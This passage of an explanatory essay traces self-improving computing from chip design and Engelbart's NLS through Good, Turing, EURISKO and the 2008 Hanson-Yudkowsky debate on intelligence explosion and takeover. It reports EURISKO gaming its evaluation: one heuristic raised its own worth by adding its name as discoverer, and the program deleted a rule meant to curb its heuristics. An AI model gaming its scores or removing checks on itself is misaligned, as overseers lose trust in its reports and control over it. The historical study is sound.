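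That comparison is only a rough guide. Eighteen times as many researchers may produce less than 18 times as much because they duplicate one another's work. Chip companies also spend research money on goals other than density, such as lower power use and new kinds of product. But both problems would have to be very large to account for a factor of 18. The figure already includes the benefit of better tools. Researchers in 2014 had far better computers and design programs than researchers in 1971, yet each contributed much less to the growth rate.

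There are two possible reasons why using computers to design better computers didn't make chip density double faster. The tools may have helped a great deal while each doubling became harder, so that the industry needed the gains just to keep the same pace. The growth in wiring and verification supports this explanation. Or the tools may have sped up design while something else, such as printing, set the pace. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the record of chip density can't separate them. Only a comparison with engineers who kept their old computers could, and that comparison came up in a 2008 dispute about self-improving machines.

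In either case, the field's progress did not accelerate as design tools improved. By the later decades the tools were necessary, since nobody could lay out or check a chip with millions of transistors by hand, and without them the growth rate would surely have fallen. Even with them, steady progress required a workforce that grew by about 7% a year.

Chip sales paid for those researchers. Spencer reported in the mid-1990s that sales had grown by more than 30% a year for three years, because people kept finding new uses for cheaper computing. The industry's strongest feedback loop may therefore have run through its customers, whose spending paid for more researchers, and only partly through the engineers' own computers. Unlike better machine tools, which had reduced the demand for machine tools, better chips generally led buyers to buy more.

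## Early plans for a self-improving system, 1962 to 1985

Most engineers who used computers to design computers wanted a finished machine, and the improvement loop was a by-product. A few researchers set out to start one. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, listed self-improvement among seven problems to study (Hall, *Self-improving AI*, 2007). In the following decades, Douglas Engelbart tried to use computers to make people better at building computer tools, while I. J. Good and Douglas Lenat hoped that machines would do the improving themselves.

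### Engelbart's plan

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, proposed that people could solve harder problems by working at a screen with a computer helping them from minute to minute. Even programmers rarely used computers this way at the time. People would need new methods and training as well as new equipment, so Engelbart wanted to develop all three together.

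Engelbart recommended starting with four to six people, who would build tools for computer programming and use them in their own work. Programming suited the experiment because code has an exact form that a computer can process, and it is easy to check whether a finished program works. More importantly, the research itself required a lot of programming, so a tool that helped programmers would help the team build the next tool. He called this feedback "regenerative". He suggested telling the team to become good at whatever kind of programming their research required.

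Engelbart had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but by 1962 he preferred a quick, rough start. The team would make the easy improvements first and then use them to make the harder ones. If the tools worked, he expected the programmers to be obviously faster at writing a new program or finding faults in an old one. If no gain was obvious after a year or so, the team would turn to more careful science.

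Engelbart planned to split the work once the idea had been shown to work. One group would keep making tools for the researchers, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", while another turned the results into practical systems for outside users, probably starting with programmers. The first general system would include a toolmaker's kit so that users could extend the system to suit their own jobs.

The report has no measurements of the system because nobody had built it. In an imaginary demonstration, a user named Joe estimates that three people working together on the system are perhaps ten times as effective as three people without it. This invented figure shows how large a gain Engelbart hoped for.

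### What the laboratory built

In the mid-1960s Engelbart's laboratory at SRI built NLS, an interactive computer system with a mouse, windows, linked documents and tools for group work. His daughter, Christina Engelbart, writes on the Doug Engelbart Institute's website that the team immediately used its new tools and methods in its own work. This probably kept the time between versions short, because the people who found faults could also fix them. The laboratory later brought in outside users, who helped the team decide what to improve.

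Engelbart demonstrated the system in 1968 to about 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco. The economist Robin Hanson wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 that the demonstration was the first time the public had seen a mouse, and that it also introduced hypertext, email and video conferencing. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, Engelbart also presented his method, telling the audience that the experimental system was for the real-life use of the team developing it.

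The demonstration proved that the tools worked and that a small team could build them within a few years. It couldn't show how much of the team's speed came from using its own tools, since that would have required comparing the team with a similar one that didn't use them.

The laboratory eventually lost its funding. Christina Engelbart writes that innovation stopped only when the money ran out, and assumes that sponsors withdrew because the work had diverged from mainstream computing, which was turning to personal computers, office automation and AI. This is a family account, and she is guessing at the sponsors' motives. She also says that the laboratory didn't design NLS as a commercial product, which helps explain why the loss of sponsors could stop the work. Chip companies could fund the next generation of chips by selling the current one, but Engelbart depended on sponsors.

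### Why the laboratory did not pull ahead

Hanson's post described an imaginary company, UberTool, that would use a set of tools to improve one another in a rapid burst until it could "take over the world". Hanson thought Engelbart had come closest to carrying out such a plan. Engelbart saw early on that computer tools were unusually good at improving one another, knew in detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team for many years. Hanson asked what odds of taking over the world one could reasonably have given that team. He didn't answer, but the example suggests that they were low. Engelbart never predicted anything of the kind, and even in these favourable conditions his team gained no runaway lead over the rest of computing.

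Yudkowsky, who was debating self-improving machines with Hanson that year, replied on Overcoming Bias that the tools had helped with too little of the work. Engelbart was right that editing text on a screen was much easier than using a typewriter. But suppose he believed that writers spent a sixth of their time struggling with the typewriter, when the true share was a tenth of that, or one-sixtieth. Removing the struggle would then raise their output by about 2%, when he expected 20%:

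1 / (1 − 1/6) = 1.20

1 / (1 − 1/60) ≈ 1.02

Writers spend the rest of their time thinking of good sentences and arguments, which a word processor can't do. Yudkowsky argued that inventing a better computer system also depends mainly on this hidden mental work. If so, each round of better tools would have added far less than the one before, and Engelbart's team would have got a single boost, much as a compiler gets faster only once by compiling itself.

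Yudkowsky also pointed out that a small team gets most of its technology from other people. If it produces 1% of the progress it relies on, making its own work 50% more productive adds only 0.5% to the total. Engelbart's programmers could write better software for themselves, but this did little to speed up the companies that made their processors and screens.

Neither writer had figures for how fast the laboratory's programmers worked, and Yudkowsky admitted to inferring a lot from one paper. The typewriter example may also be unfair to the plan, because Engelbart started with programming, and tools for searching, changing and testing code probably help with a larger share of a programmer's work than a word processor does with a writer's. The point about outside technology is stronger, because it holds even if the tools were very good. A team that programmed twice as fast would still have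 had to wait for the same new computers as everyone else.

One reader commented that Engelbart had more or less succeeded, because the whole computing industry had built the UberTool. The reader argued that the internet and search engines were helping people think and work together, and that engineers could not have placed two billion transistors on a chip without using existing chips. Yudkowsky partly agreed, writing that the mouse did take over the world, but in "a broad slow cascade" that became part of ordinary economic growth.

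The reader was right that the loop was much larger than one laboratory. But the transistor example shows only that making new chips requires old ones, not how much the old ones speed up progress. The industry also adopted only part of Engelbart's system. Another reader noted that people never replaced the standard keyboard with the one-handed keyboard that his team expected them to learn. Engelbart had counted on training users as well as equipping them, but the public preferred devices that took little training, like the mouse.

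### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, expected machines to run the loop without people. His best-known version of the argument is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
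2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

The first step is a definition, and few people would dispute the second. The third is also fairly convincing, because if people built the machine and it designs much better than they do, it can presumably design something better than anything they have built, including itself.

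The move from better machines to an explosion is harder to justify. Each machine could design a better one while the gains shrank, so that the total improvement stayed limited however many machines followed. The gains would keep growing only if the machines' ability improved faster than the next design got harder, and the four steps give no reason to expect this. The steps also cover only design. Someone still has to build and test each new machine, and a faster designer would not shorten the weeks a factory needs to make a chip.

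An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), made a more modest claim. It defined "explosive" progress as far faster than had ever happened in any science, so a burst of discoveries could qualify even if it later slowed down. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it more likely that there was none.

Good's argument assumes that people first build an ultraintelligent machine through ordinary research, and that the intelligence explosion follows. Good thought they would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both before they could build it. Unlike the first tongs, which could be poor, the first ultraintelligent machine has to be better than its makers at every kind of intellectual work, so the hardest step comes before machines begin designing better machines.

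The definition may be stricter than necessary for the argument, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing such machines could start the same process. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) required only that a machine be "good enough" for people to put it to work designing a better one.

Good's 1962 essay described how people might build a machine that could design a better one. They would begin with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much on one with that of a baby. A "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he still thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. Both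 forecasts were wrong. He underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but we can't judge from this whether he was right about what would happen after someone built it.

### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) had proposed a much simpler starting point, a program that simulates a child's mind and is then educated. He estimated that sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might be able to write a program as capable as an adult mind, and he wanted a faster method. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and would therefore be easy to program.

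Turing assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Even twenty years of full-time teaching by one adult would be less than 1% of the 3,000 person-years that sixty programmers would work in fifty years. Hall thinks Turing underestimated how much mechanism a child needs, since AI researchers had more trouble programming the ability to learn than anything else in the next half-century.

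Turing's child machine resembles an ordinary seed tool because it can be simple and ignorant as long as it can learn. It also doesn't have to design a successor. Turing expected great ability to come at the end of a long education, whereas Good's argument requires it at the start. Good's 1962 plan combined the two ideas: people would teach a baby machine until it knew enough to begin designing machines.

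### A program that revised its own rules of thumb

In Hall's view, two programs by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat came closest to this kind of learning. The earlier one, AM (1976), explored elementary mathematics. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which ideas to modify and to judge which results looked interesting. It did well at first, but its progress dwindled. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute this to its inability to find new heuristics for the new areas it opened up. The obvious remedy was a program that looked for better heuristics the way AM had looked for mathematical ideas.

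Lenat called that program EURISKO and reported on six years of work in a 1983 paper, *EURISKO*. According to the paper, the program stored each concept as a record with labelled entries called slots. The record for a weapon in a game, for example, had slots for its type, its chance of hitting a target and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. EURISKO chose a task from a list ranked by priority, ran the heuristics that seemed relevant, and updated the records and the list. It also stored heuristics as records, so it could use one heuristic to change another.

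EURISKO once changed an "and" to an "or" in the conditions of a successful heuristic to make it more general. The new version passed the first check for relevance much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One that survived further use prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

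EURISKO's best-known success was in the wargame Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO then varied the fleet, simulated battles lasting 2 to 30 minutes each, and looked for design rules that distinguished winning fleets from losing ones. It lowered the worth it assigned to energy guns, because ships could carry enough armour to make the guns useless. It found one useful ship by accident, when a lifeboat survived round after round because no weapon in the simulation could hit it.

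By 1982 EURISKO had spent about 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. Its fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle an opponent with 20 ships sank about 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange of fire and lost 5. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. The fleet won the tournament, although nobody involved with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

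Much of this success came from finding loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. A player thinking about real navies might not have looked for this trick, which would be useless outside the game.

Lenat also did much of the work. After about every 12 hours of running, he removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and the program 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. The system's closure was well below 100%, because it relied on a person to judge many of its products.

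EURISKO also worked on computer hardware. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons describe using it to invent devices for three-dimensional chips. They report some new designs, including a compact device that computed two logical functions at once. About one in 500 of the plausible candidates EURISKO examined was interesting. Engineers would have had to turn the devices into working computers before the program could gain anything from them, so each round of improvement would have taken a long time.

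### Where EURISKO stalled

EURISKO was much less successful at improving itself. Lenat let it modify its own control program, but he reports that its attempts always produced bugs. One new heuristic quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Any safeguard in code that EURISKO could change was vulnerable to the same kind of manipulation, so Lenat prevented it from changing a small part of the program. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, but EURISKO solved that problem by deleting this heuristic early on.

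In mathematics, EURISKO evaluated about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to the branches of mathematics it was applied to. Lenat thought the subject might already be too well explored, or that he had organised the program's knowledge too rigidly.

Lenat argues that the wider difficulty arose because small changes work only on short descriptions. AM represented mathematical ideas in the programming language Lisp, which can express many of them in a line or two, so a small change to a definition often produced another sensible idea. As AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page, and random changes rarely produced anything useful. Heuristics were harder still to improve this way, since many had conditions or actions more than a page long.

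The solution was to break each heuristic into many small slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce good heuristics again. Lenat and his colleagues did much of this reorganising over several years, though EURISKO also came to suggest new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found. The bottleneck was finding better ways to describe ideas, the part of the work EURISKO did least well. Without new descriptions, each round of discoveries made the next round harder instead of helping to sustain the loop.

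Outsiders also saw the limits. In *Discovery Systems*, an MIT working paper, Haase (1987) observed that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

### The charge of a "bootstrap fallacy"

After several decades of similar results, some researchers in AI and cognitive science began to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". They held that every learning machine will eventually stop improving, as AM and EURISKO did. Hall accepts that every system people had tried did stop, but asks whether every possible system must.

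Besides the record of failed programs, Hall considers two arguments for the charge. One is that animals learn but have clear limits. Chimpanzees will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and individual humans don't improve without limit either. The other is about inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to go beyond the examples it has seen. Strong assumptions make learning fast but restrict what the learner can discover, while weak ones leave too many possibilities to search. In AM, for example, Lisp made some ideas easy to find and others very hard.

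Hall distinguishes unlimited self-improvement from building an equally intelligent machine and from running faster. People could build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and it could build another, without either being able to build a more intelligent one. An AI that ran a thousand times as fast as a person could read a book in a second, but it might just reach the same limit sooner.

Hall replies that, by this reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, since larger organisms offer many more possibilities to search. Evolution kept producing more complex organisms, so some process can avoid the limit. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that such a process is impossible, but it doesn't show programmers how to build one, and evolution took billions of years.

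Hall finds the example of science more convincing. A single scientist forgets things, gets attached to wrong ideas and eventually dies, but the scientific community can replace its members and try out different assumptions, and there is no obvious limit to what it can learn. If people can build a machine as capable as a scientist, they can build a community of such machines, which could go on learning as science does.

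This answers the objection that improvement must stop, but gives little indication of how fast it would be. Hall describes the growth of science and technology as exponential. The chip industry's growth was also exponential, but sustaining it took more and more researchers. A community of machines could likewise keep improving even as each advance became harder than the last.

Hall also expected a slow start. Like Good, Hall thought capable machines had to come before rapid self-improvement, but thought one such machine would not be enough. People would have to raise AI from ordinary human ability to the level of research scientists and then assemble a community of such machines. Turning even a complete theory of the mind into working software would take years.

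Hall's forecast that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, has held up poorly. Hall made it because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of AI in 2007, but by 2026 AI systems were writing most of the new code at Anthropic. AI became useful for building more AI without first becoming better than people at everything, which is closer to the condition Good set in 1959 than to the one he set in 1965.

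## The 2008 dispute over whether computing already improves itself

Engelbart and Lenat tried to start an improvement loop, and Good expected one to begin once someone built a clever enough machine. In 2008 Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Overcoming Bias, argued that the computer industry had been running one for decades. Engineers design each generation of chips on computers that contain the previous one, so Tyler saw Moore's law as the record of a system improving itself.

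Yudkowsky replied in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), summing up Tyler's view as "chip engineers use computers now, so Moore's Law is already recursive!" He admitted that this was a strawman. Tyler answered that the words weren't his, but that he would happily defend the idea. In his version, the advances in each generation of computers accumulate and speed up work on the next.

The exchange was part of a longer debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. They disagreed about whether a single AI could go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book, reports that Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%. If Tyler was right that computers had been improving themselves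 for fifty years, and the result was only steady growth, then a self-improving AI might also produce only steady growth. Yudkowsky therefore had to explain why engineers using computers were a different case.

### One bond or many

Yudkowsky began with the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend is persuaded to invest and buys a ten-year bond for $10,000, which pays $500 a year, but spends the $500 too. The friend correctly points out that past earnings have now raised future earnings, but this has happened only once. After t years the friend has earned $100,500 × t instead of $100,000 × t, and both totals grow linearly.

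Next, the friend offers to buy a $100 bond every year. To test whether this is a strong feedback loop, Yudkowsky imagined a $10,000 windfall. Someone who buys $100 of bonds a year regardless will spend the windfall, so their later income won't change. Someone who invests half of any windfall will put $5,000 into bonds, earn an extra $250 a year at 5% interest, and use part of that to buy more bonds. Someone who invests 0.1% will buy $10 of bonds and earn an extra 50 cents a year. Yudkowsky accepted that this last case is a real loop, but one so weak that any stronger loop would easily outgrow it.

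In the final version the friend has $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest. If y is the value of the bonds, t is the time in years and dy/dt is the rate at which y grows, then:

dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y = 0.04y

y = $100,000 × e^(0.04t)

With the interest reinvested, the bonds are worth about $332,000 after 30 years. If the friend had spent all the interest, they would still be worth $100,000. A compiler that speeds itself up by recompiling itself is like the single bond. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether chipmaking was more like the single bond or the bonds with reinvested interest.

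### Intel with computers from 1998 or 2018

He answered with a counterfactual test of how much progress would change if the makers had much older or newer versions of their own tool. If engineers at Intel could use only computers from 1998, ten years earlier, how much longer would the next generation of chips take? If they instead received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the machines but learn nothing from how they were built, how much sooner would it arrive?

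If progress depended strongly on the engineers' computers, the old machines might slow it to the 1998 pace, measured by the number of transistors added each year. The new machines might speed it up tenfold, so that transistor counts doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 18 until chips reached the 2018 level. Yudkowsky thought both effects would be far smaller, and expected a doubling to take about 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones.

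These figures were guesses. Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel, and he invited corrections from anyone who had. He reasoned that Intel probably spent much less on computers than on salaries and factories, so a lack of computing power was unlikely to be holding its researchers back. Low spending is weak evidence for this, because something a company badly needs may be cheap.

If the guess is right, the loop is very weak. At one doubling every 18 months, computers improve about a hundredfold in ten years. A hundredfold change in the engineers' computers would therefore change the pace of progress by only about 6%.

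A commenter called GenericThinker objected that nobody could design modern chips on 1998 hardware. The chips had hundreds of millions of transistors or more, and engineers had to simulate each design to find errors before making the chip. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines and spend more on computers, though still only a small share of its income. He accepted that simulating the physics of new kinds of chip might be harder.

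His guess depends heavily on this reply, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the 2018 computers would save a month because engineers spend about one month in every 18 waiting for their computers. With machines a hundred times slower, that month of waiting would become about a hundred months, and a doubling would take almost ten years. To finish a doubling in only 19 months, the engineers would have to avoid nearly all of that wait, either by using about a hundred old machines in place of each modern one or by simulating much less.

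### A former Intel employee's estimate

A commenter named Jed thought Yudkowsky's specific claim was wrong. He had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, which develops methods of making chips. In his experience, more computing power led to faster progress, probably in close to direct proportion.

Jed's main example was the critical path, the slow route through a chip that limits how fast the whole chip can run. Engineers need physically realistic simulations to find these routes and check their fixes. The better the simulation, the less safety margin they have to leave, and the available computing power usually determined how good the simulation could be. When another commenter suggested that engineers could simply shrink an existing design, Jed answered that critical paths change unpredictably when a chip shrinks, so even this requires good simulations.

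Jed also doubted that Intel could replace fast computers with large numbers of slow ones. Software that runs efficiently on many processors is hard to write and much harder to change later, and few people could do the work.

When Yudkowsky asked for a rough estimate, Jed preferred to compare Intel with a version of itself that always had computers from ten years later or earlier. With the later computers, engineers might finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster. This roughly fitted Intel's history, in which chips had become hundreds of times more complex while the time to design one stayed about the same.

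But Jed assumed, as a deliberately cautious starting point, that computing power had no effect on the development of manufacturing processes, and so didn't conclude that the number of transistors on a chip would grow hundreds of times faster. That number depended on the manufacturing process, which engineers improved partly through physical experiments, many of which a faster computer wouldn't speed up. Under this assumption, Intel would have used its extra computing power to try more radical designs, such as chips in which far more of the circuits worked at the same time. With much less computing power, it would have had to design more cautiously and release new designs more slowly.

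On that assumption, both writers could be nearly right. Moore's law is strictly about the number of transistors, as another commenter pointed out, and better computers might hardly change how fast that number doubles. But Yudkowsky was using the name loosely for many exponential trends in computing, including speed, and if Jed is right, some of those would have changed much more. If process development also depended on computing power, the number of transistors would also double faster, but Jed called this a very big "if".

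Yudkowsky thanked Jed and said he hadn't known how heavily Intel relied on physical simulations. He asked whether Moore's law should slow down, since individual processors had stopped getting much faster and chipmakers were putting several on each chip instead. Jed thought Intel could get most of the benefit of several processors for at least ten years, but would find it harder to make major changes to its simulation software.

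Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on self-improving AI, dates the break in the processor speed trend to 2004 and notes that transistor density had stayed on track. So Moore's law did not need individual processors to keep getting faster at the old rate. This only partly tests the loop, because engineers could still increase their total computing power by adding processors.

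Tyler had a different objection, that Yudkowsky had done "the wrong sum". He agreed that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects on work at Intel, but argued that they also helped people elsewhere write design software, publish useful information online and develop other computer equipment, all of which Intel then used. A fairer test would give everyone old computers, not just Intel. Nobody in the discussion estimated how much that would slow progress, and it would be hard to guess because it would affect so many industries in so many ways.

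### Researchers who run on the chips they design

To show what a strong loop would look like, Yudkowsky imagined researchers who were simulations of human minds, running on the chips they designed. Everyone else, including customers and investors, would run on the same chips, and robots would speed up enough to keep pace with them. He didn't think any of this would happen, and he thought it left out the more interesting possibility that minds could become smarter as well as faster.

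For ordinary human researchers, he wrote Moore's law as:

s = R(t) = e^t

Here s is the speed of computers, t is calendar time, and R is the research curve, which gives the speed that researchers have reached after a given time. One unit of t is the time in which speeds grow by a factor of e (about 2.718), which is about 26 months if speeds double every 18 months.

Let y be subjective time, the time researchers have lived through. Human brains run at a constant speed, so for human researchers y grows in step with calendar time, t, and the history of chips can't show which of the two progress depends on. Yudkowsky thought progress was more likely to depend on how long researchers had worked than on calendar time, so he replaced t with y, which gives s = e^y.

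If the researchers run on computers, they live through s units of subjective time for each unit of calendar time. Their subjective time therefore grows at the rate s:

dy/dt = s = e^y

To solve the equation, divide both sides by e^y and integrate, which gives e^(−y) = C − t. Taking logarithms gives:

y = −ln(C − t)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and C is a constant that depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, the difference C − t shrinks towards zero and y grows without limit.

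The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then run twice as fast, so they finish their next 18 months of work in nine calendar months.

| Doubling | Researchers' own time | Calendar time | Total calendar time | Computer speed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months | 2 times the original |
| Second | 18 months | 9 months | 27 months | 4 times |
| Third | 18 months | 4.5 months | 31.5 months | 8 times |
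| Fourth | 18 months | 2.25 months | 33.75 months | 16 times |

The calendar times add up to 36 months, however many doublings there are. The equation reaches infinity sooner, after about 26 months, because in it the researchers speed up continuously rather than only after each doubling. Neither date is a forecast, because infinite computation in a finite time is impossible under known physics, so growth on the research curve would have to slow before then.

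A flat stretch in the research curve would also stall the loop. Yudkowsky supposed that with human researchers, chips would stop improving from 2020 until a breakthrough in 2030. Simulated researchers would need the same ten years of work to reach it. During those years s would stay constant, so they would get no faster, and y would grow only linearly. If they were already running 64 times as fast as people, the stall would last about eight calendar weeks, but if the breakthrough never came, they would never get any faster.

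Yudkowsky then applied the same test to the simulated researchers as to Intel. If they received chips from six doublings in the future, with no new knowledge, they would immediately progress 64 times as fast in calendar time. He had expected a slightly larger improvement in Intel's computers to shorten its doubling time by only a month. The two cases differ because faster chips speed up everything the simulated researchers do, but only part of what Intel's engineers do.

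The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that only thinking speed limits the work. Researchers who think 64 times as fast still need to run experiments and build factories. Yudkowsky allowed for this, writing that if sensors and robots were the limiting resource, the equation should use their rate of progress instead of that of chips.

### Facts and definitions

Hanson replied that if "recursive" meant accelerating growth, someone would have to show that Yudkowsky's researchers, or any other system, had it. The word could also mean a loop in which each factor helps the next one grow, but it would still be unclear whether the loop accelerated.

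Yudkowsky rejected both definitions. By adding recursion, he meant changing a process that follows y = F(t) into one that follows dy/dt = F(y), so that its output sets its speed. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's discussion of Intel contained no such equations and seemed to return to the ordinary idea of a loop. Yudkowsky then said that recursion wasn't simply true or false of a system, and that the useful question was whether changing Intel's computers would affect its progress tremendously or only slightly. Hanson asked where the line between the two was, and doubted that anyone could draw it outside a very simple model.

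By this stage they were arguing partly about facts and partly about a word.

| Question | Type | Positions in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Do chip engineers design chips on computers? | Fact | Everyone agreed that they do |
| How much would ten-year-old computers slow Intel down? | Fact | Yudkowsky guessed about a month per doubling; Jed expected much slower design work but was unsure about transistor counts |
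| How much would progress slow if everyone had old computers? | Fact | Tyler thought this was the effect that mattered; nobody gave a figure |
| Does the loop explain the steady pace of Moore's law? | Fact | Tyler thought so; Yudkowsky doubted it |
| Is a weak loop "recursive"? | Meaning | Tyler counted any loop whose gains build up; Yudkowsky was interested only in strong ones |

The fourth question matters more than the last, and steady growth alone can't settle it. Yudkowsky suggested another explanation for the steady pace. Customers might value each doubling of computing power about equally, so Intel would spend just enough to deliver the next one. In 2013 he added that Intel might have adjusted its research spending to match the industry's expectations of Moore's law. He thought someone at Intel could confirm or refute this, but he didn't have the data.

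### Hanson's case for ordinary growth

Hanson agreed with Tyler that tools often improve one another. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second, and these links often form cycles. A particularly good set of tools may improve quickly for a while, but such bursts usually end. He thought at most three bursts had ever substantially raised the world economy's growth rate, and he usually named these as the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

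When two technologies improve each other, their growth rate doesn't necessarily rise. Suppose that chips and design software both start at a level of 100, and each year each gains 10% of the other's level. Both reach 110 after one year and 121 after two, and they keep growing by 10% a year. Yudkowsky's reinvested bonds also grow at a steady rate, 4% a year.

Hanson considered this normal. Dozens of factors in an economy affect one another, and the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A writer who picks two factors that speed each other up and ignores everything else, including diminishing returns, can easily get an equation that runs to infinity. Yudkowsky's equation for the simulated researchers is open to this criticism. Hanson argued that a loop would produce such growth in practice only if it were much stronger than all the effects working against it.

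Based on historical trends, Hanson thought the world economy might move to a growth rate a hundred or a thousand times higher at some point in the next century, with the transition taking several years. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether the gains would go to one project.

In his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson gives several reasons for expecting improvements to spread. Companies buy from one another, so a successful company's suppliers gain too. Competitors learn about one another's work, and common standards make that work easier to copy. Hanson thought Engelbart's team hadn't pulled ahead because tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of makers and users. He expected AI developers to share improvements similarly, so that the whole AI industry might grow very quickly without one project getting far ahead.

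Yudkowsky expected less sharing because AI systems with different designs would represent what they learned in different ways, so relearning something might be easier than using another system's version. He also pointed out that if AI systems as a group became much more capable than people, it would be little comfort that no single system had surpassed the others.

Hanson thought the outcome depended on whether AI progress came more from a few powerful ideas about the design of a mind or from a large stock of accumulated knowledge. Twenty ideas that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective (2²⁰), but he thought even that would not be nearly enough to take over the world. He had seen little evidence that AI research produced such ideas in quick succession.

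Yudkowsky's strongest answer was that all the growth Hanson studied had come from human minds whose basic design hardly changed. People invented writing, science and computers without being able to redesign their own brains, so earlier growth might be a poor guide to an AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking. Hanson accepted in 2013 that this ability would be a new factor. But dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times. Three events can't establish much about a new kind of factor, and Hanson himself called them a weak guide.

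### Returns on reinvested thinking

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky changed the question from whether a system is recursive to how much it gains by reinvesting its improvements. He defined "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as what a system gets by putting more computing power, faster computers or better methods of thinking into work that produces still better minds. He compared this with a nuclear reactor, in which k is the average number of neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the scientists shut the reactor down.

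Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. If k is well below 1, progress fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy that already grows exponentially, which he thought was roughly Hanson's view. If k is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion. The reactor helps explain these possibilities, but it gives no value of k for an AI, and Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing by analogy.

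His evidence on chips was that Intel had invested exponentially more money and research time while the power of its processors doubled faster than the investment did. This and Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity in chips fell steeply can both be true, because they measure different things. At a doubling every two years, transistor density would have grown about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014, far more than the 18-fold increase in researchers, but its percentage growth rate stayed about the same. Which measure matters for a self-improving system depends on whether doubling its chips' power doubles the amount of useful research it can do.

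The report also describes how Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why Moore's law should continue at the same rate after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep it going. Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend as more basic than the people who produced it. In his view, engineers were working through a series of increasingly difficult problems, so faster engineers should get through them faster. Kurzweil's answer would be right if the problems got harder exactly as fast as the engineers got better, but Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that. He accepted that nobody could observe the difficulty directly, only how fast engineers had overcome it.

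He also gave a reason for treating faster researchers differently from a larger number of them. Intel hadn't doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, presumably because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. Even a hundred researchers have to wait for an experiment to finish before they can study its results. A researcher who thinks faster can start the next step sooner, although the experiment itself may take just as long.

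By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to play much part in an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI that needed more computing power could progress faster by improving its own methods or running on more existing computers than by waiting for a factory to make better chips. If so, his equation for researchers running on chips they design describes one of the slower routes to self-improvement, because each cycle requires making new hardware.

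### Naam and Vinding on an economy that improves itself

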